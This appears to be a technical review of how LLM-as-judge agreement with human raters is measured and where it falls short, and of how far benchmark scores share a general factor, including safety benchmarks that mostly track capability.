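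Even when the human judges are experts, a model's agreement rate depends on how agreement is defined. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. Agreeing with at least one expert is easier the more the experts disagree with each other.

Averaging several raters' scores cancels out some of their individual errors and gives a better standard for testing a judge. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), three evaluators with a background in German tax law all gave the same grade to only 3 of 20 statements. Their intraclass correlation was 0.37, so real differences between the statements accounted for only 37% of the variance in grades. Yet the language model judge's scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.72 with average human scores on 59 statements.

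### Newer judges on the same questions

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench in spring 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest κ, at 0.51, and a raw agreement of 84.9%. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between the two figures to chance agreement, but chance explains only part of it, because the raw figure leaves out the comparisons that people called ties. If the three verdicts are about equally common, chance agreement is one third, and a κ of 0.51 corresponds to a raw agreement of 67% with ties included.

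GPT-4 had already reached 66% agreement in 2023, so nearly three years of better models made little difference. The likely reason is that the human experts often disagreed with each other (κ = 0.49 on MT-Bench). The 2023 claim still holds for this benchmark, but it can hardly distinguish a good judge from an excellent one.

JudgeBench can, because its labels record which answer is objectively correct.

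| κ with the benchmark's labels | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, so a judge's agreement with people about which answer is nicer is poor evidence that it can recognise a correct answer. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so some of these judges might do better in normal use.

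### Results across tasks and languages

Bavaresco and colleagues tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 datasets with human ratings. GPT-4o, the best model on average, had a mean κ of 0.28 on categorical judgements and a mean Spearman correlation of 0.50 on graded ones.

Agreement varied widely around these averages. For ratings of recipes, GPT-4o correlated with the combined human scores at 0.78, compared with 0.65 for a typical single rater. For one set of judgements about dialogue, its κ was 0.05, while single raters reached 0.58. On the safety of chatbot conversations, its κ was −0.24, so it agreed with people less often than chance would predict. The models often refused to judge sensitive material, and the researchers replaced refusals with random verdicts. This moves agreement towards zero but doesn't explain a negative value.

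In the WMT25 task, language-model judges were much better at ranking systems than at judging single answers. For open-ended questions in ten languages, Claude 4 and GPT-4.1 put 95% of system pairs in the same order as the human raters, but their tie-calibrated accuracy on single answers was 0.56 and 0.57. Small models were poor at both, and Mistral 7B's ranking of systems was close to chance (0.55). Some of the systems were very weak, which makes a high system-level score easier to reach.

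For summaries of product and restaurant reviews, GPT-4.1 was the best judge both at system level, where it scored 0.91, and on single outputs, where it scored 0.51. Yet it gave perfect marks to almost every summary by several of the systems. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that judges may rank systems well by responding to incidental properties of the text instead of the criteria in the rubric. If so, judges could misrank a new system whose text has those properties without the quality.

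### Professional work graded by experts

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's automated grader on work from 44 occupations, such as legal documents and spreadsheets. Experts took over an hour each time they compared a model's work with a human professional's. The grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

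The difference looks small partly because of the scoring formula, which counts identical verdicts as 1, opposite verdicts as 0, and a tie against a win or loss as 0.5. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The experts score at most 20.8 points above that baseline and the grader at most 15.7, so the grader's margin is at most about three quarters of the experts'. OpenAI does not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

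Two other studies compare language-model judges with experts in a similar way. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses judges to assess attempts at scientific discovery, and *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) uses one to grade answers to business cases.

| Study | Measure | Two human raters | Judge and human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
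| *MKA* | same verdict on a factual check | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | κ for validity | 0.82–0.91 | 0.82 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | agreement with half credit for ties | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | scores within ten points | 46.7% | 40% |

In all four studies, language model judges agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other, though in *MKA* the judge disagrees with people on 3.8% of checks and people disagree with each other on 0.2%. When experts are almost unanimous, most of the judge's disagreements with them are probably mistakes. In the business study, neither people nor the judge gives reproducible scores.

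Average agreement can also hide low agreement on a single criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on chatbot answers to users with symptoms of psychosis. Their average κ with the human consensus was 0.66, but κ for individual judges on single criteria, such as whether the answer confirms a delusion, ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

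### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues designed a test for whether a judge is good enough to replace a person, which none of these figures settles. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out one person and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that person agrees better with the remaining raters. A t-test then shows whether the judge's shortfall is significantly smaller than ε, an allowance for how much cheaper the judge is. Calderon and colleagues use an ε of 0.1 when the judge would replace crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. The researcher repeats the comparison for each person and corrects for the number of tests. The judge passes if its shortfall is significantly smaller than ε for at least half of the people.

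This allowance lets a judge pass even when it is worse than the people it replaces. Suppose an expert and the judge are compared on 200 items. The expert agrees better with the other experts on 40 items, the judge does on 20, and they are level on 140, so the expert leads by 10 percentage points. The judge still wins the comparison with an ε of 0.2 (p is about 0.005), but not with an ε of 0.1.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench, the source of the original claim. Most items there had only two human labels and the raters often disagreed, so the data couldn't justify replacing the human raters with a model, but the failure doesn't prove that the models were worse judges than people.

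The test requires the same people to label all the items, which is rare in crowdsourcing. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares the two panels' agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like κ that also handles ordered scales. The judge may increase disagreement, which is 1 minus alpha, by at most 10%. For ratings of summaries, for example, the human panel's alpha was 0.60, so the mixed panel's could fall to 0.56. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge, it fell to 0.54, so the model failed.

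With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, language models used as judges passed in 35% of 201 model-dataset combinations, which covered 18 models and 20 datasets. The share rises to 47% if each judge uses whichever of up to five prompting methods worked best, but this figure is somewhat optimistic because the method is chosen after seeing the results. Eleven of the models were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method. The task mattered as much as the model, since every judge passed on restaurant reviews and none passed on persuasiveness.

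One dataset of photographs has known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could use it to check the test. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Passing the test means little when human judges hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is above 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fall below 0.2, including those for images, video and speech.

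The test also replaces only one label in three, while many developers want to replace all of them. A judge that passes can still rank two similar models wrongly if it consistently favours one model's style, because such a bias doesn't average out.

### Order, length and style

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the order of two answers changes a model judge's verdict, using pairs of similar answers written by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of pairs and Claude-v1 for 24%, mostly because it tended to pick whichever answer came first.

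Norman and colleagues measured how far the win rate of the answer shown first departs from 50% when a judge sees every pair in both orders. For the judges of 2026, this ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.4 and GPT-5.4 at 8.3. A judge with a small average departure can still change its verdicts with the order, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out. When the order was swapped, the median judge of 16 changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of the harder JudgeBench pairs.

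Running each comparison in both orders reveals order bias, but repeating the same prompt does not. Qwen 3 8B had the largest order bias and also the most repeatable verdicts, with a reliability of 0.992. A developer who runs both orders can count reversed verdicts as ties, but this takes twice as many runs. Randomizing the order takes only one run per comparison and cancels the bias on average, but leaves individual verdicts unreliable. Neither method makes the judge more accurate when two answers are close in quality.

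The bias towards long answers has shrunk. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers that contained lists by adding a reworded copy of each list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 9%. For all 21 judges of 2026, the correlation between difference in length and verdict was below 0.011. However, this correlation was measured on ordinary answers, not deliberately padded ones.

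The effect of style is harder to isolate, because rewriting an answer in another style can change its quality. A 2023 experiment gives an idea of how large the effect could be. Zheng and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations, and its average grade from GPT-4 rose from 2.7 to 6.0 out of 10, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35 to 37. They conclude that the model had learned a style that GPT-4 prefers. People may well prefer it too, so the higher grade isn't necessarily an error, but it would mislead a developer who took it as a measure of knowledge.

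### Preference for related models

In the MT-Bench data, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. Zheng and colleagues thought the data too limited to show that the models favoured their own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that in simple comparisons a strong model may score its own answers highly because they are good, and therefore subtracts a gold-standard score for each answer from the judge's score.

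After controlling for quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers and those of other models from the same developer. Llama and Mistral judges did not favour their own families, and Llama 3 8B was harsher on its own answers. The self-preference was about as large as the quality gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so it could reverse a close ranking but not a clear one.

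Later estimates of judges' preference for their own model family are also small and inconsistent. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how often judges chose their own family with how often other judges chose it. The difference was +3.8% for Gemma, +2.6% for Llama and −2.8% for Qwen. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no detectable preference in any of three families. Both studies use other language models as part of the baseline, so they can't detect a preference that all the judges share.

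OpenAI's GDPval grader agreed less with experts on work by capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to self-preference. But experts also agreed less with each other when the model's work was good, which explains part of the drop.

A developer can reduce the problem by choosing a judge from a different family than the models under test, but this may not remove it entirely. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, even those from other families.

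### Several judges make the same mistakes

Another common correction is to let several models vote. This works well if their errors are independent. If the errors have an average correlation of *r*, then *k* judges are worth only

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.2. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the correlation among ten open-weight judges was 0.21, and they were worth 3.5. Adding more judges of the same kind would help little, because the formula never exceeds 1/*r*, or 2.6 and 4.9 in these two cases.

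Varying the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training did not eliminate the shared errors. Combining several prompts helps modestly. In Omar and colleagues' test, a majority vote over different prompts passed in 41% of combinations, compared with 37% for a plain prompt.

Shared errors also make results look more certain than they are. If ten judges each compare the same 100 pairs of answers, they produce 1,000 votes, but a significance test that treats those votes as independent will find differences too easily. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* instead counts each pair of answers as one observation.

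Language model judges can all agree and still be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges chose the wrong label on 51 of about 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of the 51 cases, the judges labelled two texts as contradictory when the correct label was something else. A developer who sent human raters only the items the judges disagreed on would have missed these mistakes, so human raters also have to check some items on which the judges agree.

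## Agreement among benchmarks across many models

Developers often publish a new model's scores on dozens of benchmarks. Moonshot AI, for example, reported 43 scores for Kimi K2.5. But a long list of benchmarks may contain less independent evidence than its length suggests, just as nine judges with shared errors can provide only about as much evidence as two independent ones. If so, a developer could run a few benchmarks and predict the other scores. To find out how far benchmarks agree, researchers collect the scores of many models in a score matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.

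### A small score matrix

The scores in this example are invented.

| | Maths | Coding | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 74 | 76 | 90 |
| Model B | 52 | 78 | 80 |
| Model C | 48 | 42 | 60 |
| Model D | 26 | 44 | 50 |
| Average | 50 | 60 | 70 |

Two numbers per model are enough to reproduce all twelve scores. One is general strength, *g*, which is 2 for A, 1 for B, −1 for C and −2 for D. The other, *l*, is a lean towards maths and away from coding, which is 1 for A, −2 for B, 2 for C and −1 for D.

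maths = 50 + 10*g* + 4*l*
coding = 60 + 10*g* − 4*l*
reading = 70 + 10*g*

Principal component analysis finds such numbers from the scores alone. The first principal component is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation among models as possible. Here it weights the three benchmarks equally, corresponds to *g* and explains 90% of the variance. The second component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and here it corresponds to *l* and explains the other 10%. Once the averages are subtracted, these two components reproduce the table exactly, so it has rank 2.

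Benchmarks can rank models differently even when the first component is dominant. For example, if four models rank A, B, C, D in maths and B, A, D, C in coding, the two benchmarks disagree on the order of two of the six pairs.

Matrix completion uses the same structure to predict missing scores. Suppose a new model scores 62 in maths and 80 in reading, and nobody has tested its coding. The reading score implies that *g* is 1, the maths score then implies that *l* is 0.5, and the predicted coding score is 68. With general strength alone, the best prediction would be 71. In a real matrix, most cells are empty and the benchmark weights are unknown. A program starts with guessed weights, finds the numbers for each model that best fit the known scores, then finds the best weights for those numbers, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving.

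### Predicting scores with BenchPress

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, applied this idea to 84 models and 133 benchmarks. They gathered public scores up to May 2026 and kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with scores for at least eight models. Even after this filtering, only 2,604 of the 11,172 model-benchmark pairs (23.3%) have a score.

Their program, BenchPress, first converts each percentage *s* to log(*s* / (100 − *s*)). This stretches differences near 0 and 100, where scores bunch together. It then puts all benchmarks on a common scale, predicts each empty cell from the model's average, the benchmark's average and two factors, and converts the result back to a percentage.

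To test it, the researchers hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them. The median error was 4.6 points. Real scores are also inexact, since different evaluation software can shift a result on the same benchmark by more than 5 points.

One piece of evidence for choosing two factors is that a standard completion method had the lowest error on hidden scores with two, and the error rose when the researchers added more. This shows how many factors the data can support, which may be fewer than the number of distinct abilities. Each model has only 31 known scores on average, so a real third factor could be too hard to estimate.

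The other evidence comes from smaller tables without gaps, for which the researchers could calculate principal components directly.

| Benchmarks | Models | Variance explained by one component | By two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

These tables are much smaller than the full matrix. Six models can differ in at most five independent ways, so two components would explain 40% of the variance even if all five mattered equally. The only table with more than 11 models covers four benchmarks. The evidence that two factors describe 133 benchmarks therefore comes mainly from the prediction test.

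The first factor is general capability. All 133 benchmarks have positive weights of similar size on it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 score highest and Llama 3.2 1B scores lowest. The second factor separates kinds of task, with coding and long documents at one end and competition maths and web search by agents at the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher on it than GPT-5.5, so it doesn't rank models by strength. Zeng and Papailiopoulos mention that this factor may partly reflect how much developers trained their models on each kind of task.

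### Five benchmarks in place of 133

A developer with a limited budget has to choose which benchmarks to run. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used a program that repeatedly added the benchmark that most reduced the error in predicting all the others. The first five were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields), Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro (knowledge of 14 subjects) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). The median prediction error over the whole table was 3.93 points with these five scores and 4.55 points with five cheaper benchmarks.

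Both figures make the predictions look somewhat more accurate than they are. The program chose the five benchmarks using the same table that served as the test, and the five known scores count as predictions with zero error. If every model had all five, these scores would make up 420 of the 2,604 cells, or 16%.

A stricter test used 27 models, predicting each one's scores from a table of models released before it. With one randomly chosen score from the new model revealed, the typical median error was 9.2 points. It fell to 4.8 with five scores and 2.6 with ten. The revealed scores again count as zero error. This matters most with ten revealed, because some of these models have little more than 20 scores, so almost half of their errors are then zero.

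The researchers also checked whether predicted scores put models in the right order, by comparing pairs of models on the same benchmark where at least one of the two scores was predicted. BenchPress ordered 83.8% of all pairs correctly, and 92.1% of those whose true scores differed by at least five points. Accuracy on the closer pairs, about a quarter of the total, can only be estimated because the reported figures are medians over benchmarks, but it was roughly 56%, little better than chance. A developer could use BenchPress to rule out clearly weaker models, but would have to run the benchmark to choose between two similar ones.

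### Where the predictions fail

BenchPress's prediction errors vary about 40-fold from model to model. It does worse on models that have few known scores, score low, lack built-in reasoning or have no close counterpart in the table. It also does worse on benchmarks where models' scores differ widely, where few models have scores, or where no other benchmark correlates closely. Its predictions for new models are less accurate when it is trained on the scores of older ones, so the relationships between benchmarks probably change as models do.

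Topic mattered surprisingly little. The error did not change detectably when the researchers hid all the other benchmarks in the same category, such as maths.

Some predictions are much more reliable than others. The researchers trained a second program to estimate each prediction's reliability from the amount of related data and how much several prediction methods disagreed. Among the 20% of predictions it rated most reliable, the median error was 1.83 points. A developer could accept those predictions and run the benchmarks for the rest.

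Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that a benchmark can still be worth running when its scores are predictable. Running it can show which tasks a model fails, and a score far above the prediction could be a sign that the model has seen the test data. A developer who relied on the prediction would never see that score. Benchmarks also influence what developers decide to improve.

### One general factor or several

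Ilić and Gignac (2024) had already found one dominant general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks. They interpreted it as achievement, meaning acquired knowledge and skill, and found little evidence of the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In later papers, Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that the general factor explains 85% of the variance, while Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports 66%.

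The research institute Epoch AI did a similar analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, on the data behind its capability index, which combines 39 benchmarks. The first component explains only about half of the variance, and the second is borderline significant. The second contrasts vision and advanced maths with tasks in which agents operate software. The five models that score highest on this second component are all versions of Claude.

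Factor analysis can give a very different count from principal component analysis. Principal components capture as much variation as possible, including the peculiarities of single benchmarks, whereas factor analysis models only the variation that benchmarks share. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) applied factor analysis to 60 models and 44 tasks and found eight factors. They named each factor after the tasks most closely related to it, such as long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning.

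Eight factors and one dominant component can describe the same scores. Researchers can rotate factors so that each task depends mainly on one of them, which divides general strength among several skills. The number of factors also depends on when researchers stop adding them. Maimon and colleagues used a threshold of 85% of the variance, along with a minimum size for each factor.

Randomly removing 30% of the models left the eight factors fairly stable, but some factors are better supported than others. The factor for social and ethical judgement correlates at most 0.38 with any task, so it explains no more than about 14% of the variance in a single task.

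Krakauer asks whether the general factor is weakening. Across five benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among seven models from the following six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to specialisation, as developers began to use different architectures and training methods. The later models also scored closer to the top of the scale, and the narrower range of scores could have the same effect.

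Seven models is also a very small sample. When Krakauer shuffled the scores to destroy any real relationship, the first component still explained 58% or more in one of 20 cases. A further drop to 64% in late 2024 is even weaker evidence because it comes from four models and four benchmarks. No second factor was statistically significant in any period Krakauer could test.

After removing the first component, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24, and took this as evidence of hidden trade-offs between abilities. But removing the component would produce an average close to this even without trade-offs. If a model's general strength is roughly the average of its five standardised scores, the remainders after subtracting it must add up to about zero, so a positive remainder on one benchmark has to be offset by negative ones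 on others. If the remainders have equal variance across the five benchmarks, their average correlation is −1/4. Only the pattern of individual correlations could reveal a trade-off. The strongest correlation, −0.80 between school arithmetic and graduate-level science, is a better candidate for evidence of one than the average.

### The sample of models can reverse a correlation

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has scores for 4,576 models on six benchmarks. They measured the number of independent signals by effective dimensionality:

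1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₖ²),

where *p*₁ is the share of variance explained by the first component, *p*₂ the share explained by the second, and so on. Six equally important components would give 6. The leaderboard's value is 1.7. BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro have a rank correlation of 0.96, so an average of all six scores counts nearly the same information twice.

Benchmarks can rank models differently even when their effective dimensionality is low. The invented table above has an effective dimensionality of only 1.2, but maths and coding put a third of the model pairs in opposite orders. On the real leaderboard, the model with the best average came 441st on the MATH benchmark. When Sha and Zhao weighted the benchmarks randomly instead of equally, a different model came first in 38% of trials.

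They also found that correlations can change sign depending on which models are included. Across all 4,576 models, MATH correlates at 0.50 with MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. Among a subset of 188 mostly well-known models with more detailed published results, the correlation is −0.64. All 15 pairs of benchmarks are positively correlated in the full set, but six are negatively correlated in the subset.

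Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to model size, but their own figures don't support this well. After controlling for size, the correlation is still negative in the subset (−0.63) and positive among the 3,502 models of known size (0.32). How models were selected for the subset may matter more. If models become well known by being good at either MATH or MuSR, selecting well-known models lowers the correlation, as selecting the top systems did for Egyptian Arabic translation.

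The consequences for a combined score are large. If two standardised benchmarks have a correlation of ρ, no weighted average can correlate with both at more than

√((1 + ρ) / 2).

For MATH and MuSR, this limit is 0.87 in the full table and 0.42 in the subset. A combined score could therefore be a poor guide to both abilities for someone choosing among well-known models, even though it works well across the whole leaderboard.

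Agreement also varies with the strength of the models. Sha and Zhao sorted the leaderboard by average score and analysed 500 models at a time. Effective dimensionality fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 among fairly strong ones, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. So the benchmarks are less interchangeable among the strongest models than among fairly strong ones, perhaps because the strongest models come from teams with different priorities.

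### Similar tasks that barely agree

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. One component explained 95% of the variance, more than in almost any other study. But two pairs of tasks with similar requirements had Kendall correlations of only 0.29 and 0.24, which means the tasks in each pair ranked two models in the same order less than two thirds of the time.

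Much of the disagreement came from the scoring. One task in a pair might give partial credit where the other gave none, or accept an alternative name for a hacking group that the other marked wrong. Technical settings had even larger effects. One benchmark cut off each response at the first line break, before Qwen3.6 had given its answer. Fixing this raised the model's score by 85.9 points.

One component can still explain 95% of the variance because the ten models range from small open ones to GPT-5.4. The large gaps between models account for most of the variance, just as outliers can dominate a correlation.

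### What the general factor could be

Much of the agreement comes from comparing models that differ widely in ability. Nearly any test will rank GPT-5.5 above a model with one billion parameters. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that benchmarks covering a long span of model release dates tend to correlate more. Krakauer tried to remove this effect by subtracting the trend over time from each benchmark. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations remained positive. All 15 correlations on the Open LLM Leaderboard also stayed positive after Sha and Zhao controlled for model size.

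The mix of models therefore explains part of the common factor, but these controls can't show how much. Models released in the same month can differ greatly in size, and models of the same size can differ in how much data they were trained on. A model trained with more computing power and better data may do better on every task, even if the tasks require unrelated abilities.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional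 at advanced maths.

Psychologists have had the same argument about human intelligence for more than a century. Charles Spearman attributed the correlations between mental tests to a single general ability. Godfrey Thomson showed that they would also arise if each test drew on a different sample of many small abilities, since any two samples would overlap. For language models, overlapping training data or a shared answer format could also produce correlations between benchmarks. Scores on the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro correlate at 0.95 on average, and Sha and Zhao conclude that the subjects measure one ability. But all 14 use multiple-choice questions, so part of that ability could be skill with the format.

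Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, compared 51 models on 12 robotics benchmarks of spatial understanding, with tasks such as pointing to a free space on a table. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.49. It fell to 0.25 when the researchers removed the effect of each model's general ability, which they estimated from nine other benchmarks. About half of the agreement therefore reflects general ability rather than anything specific to space or robots.

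These studies cannot decide between the deep and contingent explanations because they only observe finished models. Controlled training is better suited to the question because it can give models the same preparation. The answer matters to anyone who substitutes one benchmark for another. If maths and coding scores are correlated only because developers improve many abilities in parallel, one predicts the other only as long as developers continue to do so. Training a model specifically for maths would break the relationship, and nobody could detect this from the existing table.

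### Choosing benchmarks to keep

The best small set of benchmarks depends on what the developer wants it to preserve. BenchPress looks for benchmarks whose scores predict scores on the others. Maimon and colleagues similarly choose a few tasks to estimate a model's skills. They run a new model on the 12 tasks that their factors explain best, estimate its eight skills from those scores, and use the skills to predict its scores on the other 32 tasks. When they tested this on 20 models left out of the analysis, the error was unusually large for only one, the old and small bloomz-1b7.

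Navasardyan and Davtyan instead look for benchmarks that contain different information. They value each benchmark by multiplying how widely it spreads the models' scores by the share of its variance that the benchmarks already chosen can't explain. Four of their 12 benchmarks accounted for 78.5% of the total value. One of the two pointing benchmarks was chosen first, but the other was chosen fifth, despite having the second-widest spread, because it was largely predictable from the first. A weakness of this method is that random noise is also unpredictable, so an unreliable benchmark can look valuable.

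A third aim is to preserve an existing overall ranking. For the Open LLM Leaderboard, Sha and Zhao found that the best set of four benchmarks orders about 97% of model pairs the same way as all six benchmarks do, while the worst set of four matches on 88%. The best set includes both BBH and MMLU-Pro, although they are almost duplicates. The full ranking counts their shared information twice, so a set that reproduces the ranking has to do the same.

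Counting near-duplicate benchmarks separately can change a model's rank considerably. When Navasardyan and Davtyan merged two pairs of near-duplicates in their robotics benchmarks, 22 of the 51 models moved by at least three places. GPT-4o, which is relatively weak at pointing, rose nine places.

### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

A general factor creates a problem for safety tests because a model with a better safety score may be more capable without being safer. *Safetywashing* (2024) raised this concern after finding that many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability across models. Developers could therefore present ordinary technical progress as progress on safety.

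A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate with capability, since a more capable model may make fewer harmful mistakes. But the score then adds little to what capability benchmarks already measure, and a fair test of a safety method has to compare models of similar capability.

More capable models sometimes do worse on a safety benchmark. WMDP asks multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, so a higher score means more danger. Capable models tend to answer more of the questions correctly.

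An average over a whole benchmark can't show whether its questions measure different things. BenchMIRT (2026), a method from the research institute Ai2, therefore analyses individual questions. It builds on item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate a test-taker's ability and the difficulty of each question together. In the version with several abilities, the probability that a model gets a question right is

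1 / (1 + e^−(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ + *d*)).

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, *a*₁ and *a*₂ measure how much the question depends on each, and *d* is higher for easier questions. Suppose a question has a weight of 2 on reasoning and 0.5 on safety, and a model has a 50% chance of getting it right. One more unit of reasoning would raise the chance to 88%, while one more unit of safety would raise it only to 62%. The question therefore mostly measures reasoning, even if it comes from a safety benchmark.

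In *BenchMIRT*, Wiggers reports that Ai2 fitted the method to the answers of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 reasoning and safety benchmarks. Two main dimensions emerged, general reasoning and safety. WMDP and BBQ, which tests for social bias, were both more closely related to reasoning than to safety. This is plausible for BBQ, since a model has to read a short text carefully to notice whether it contains the answer. HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, contains several types of question that depend on different abilities.

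*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers eight safety benchmarks, more than 5,000 questions and 192 models. It estimates each model's ability on each benchmark, then looks for common factors among the eight abilities across 134 of the models. This method assumes that a model's answer to a question depends only on its ability on that question's benchmark. If a question about harm also rewards truthfulness, the estimated ability mixes the two, which may distort the factors. BenchMIRT's results suggest that such mixing is common enough to matter.

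With the same approach, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* predicts models' performance from 1–3% of a benchmark's questions. That would make safety testing much cheaper. But if the full benchmark's score reflects reasoning ability as well as safety, a short version that predicts that score will reflect both too.

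## Benchmark scores and human preferences between models

A company that chooses a model for a chat assistant may care less about benchmark scores than about which model its users prefer. Strong models do better on nearly every benchmark, and when models differ greatly in strength, the stronger one usually wins more user votes too. Among models of similar strength, benchmarks predict votes much less reliably, and some don't predict them at all.

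### Four models and 160 benchmarks

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) studied four chat models from Meta's 2023 Llama 2 family, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. The study's 2,104 paid annotators compared each model's answers with GPT-3.5's on a scale from 1 (Llama much better) to 7 (GPT-3.5 much better), with at least three annotators rating each comparison. The 11,291 single-turn and 2,081 multi-turn samples covered topics from factual questions to writing and safety. The researchers averaged the ratings within 55 categories and subcategories, then correlated these averages with the models' scores on 160 benchmarks, counting each MMLU subject separately.

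Most benchmarks correlated strongly with human preferences. The most strongly correlated included HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a text), ARC (school science), PIQA (everyday physics), TriviaQA and some MMLU subjects, such as nutrition and sociology. OpenBookQA (also school science) and SIQA (social common sense) had little or no correlation with preferences.

Human ratings in some categories did not rise with benchmark scores. In adversarial harmfulness, adversarial dishonesty and safety, people tended to give lower ratings to models with higher benchmark scores. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break rules about harm, honesty and safety more easily. Ratings for language assistance (making a sentence friendlier, for example) and open question answering were unrelated to scores on most benchmarks. The question-answering result surprised the researchers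 because some of the benchmarks consist of such questions.

### What four models can show

Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a benchmark unrelated to human preferences would still reproduce the human ranking one time in 24. Among 160 independent benchmarks of this kind, about seven would match it perfectly. High Pearson correlations can also arise by chance. With four models and normally distributed scores, every value from −1 to 1 is equally likely when there is no real relationship, so about 16 of the 160 correlations would exceed 0.8.

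Far more benchmarks tracked human preferences than we would expect by chance. But the benchmarks aren't independent tests, because the four models belong to one family and differ mainly in size, and anything that improves with size will correlate with anything else that does. The study is good evidence that larger Llama 2 models scored higher and that people preferred them. It can't show whether HellaSwag would identify the better of two models of the same size, or whether HellaSwag is a better guide to human preferences than OpenBookQA.

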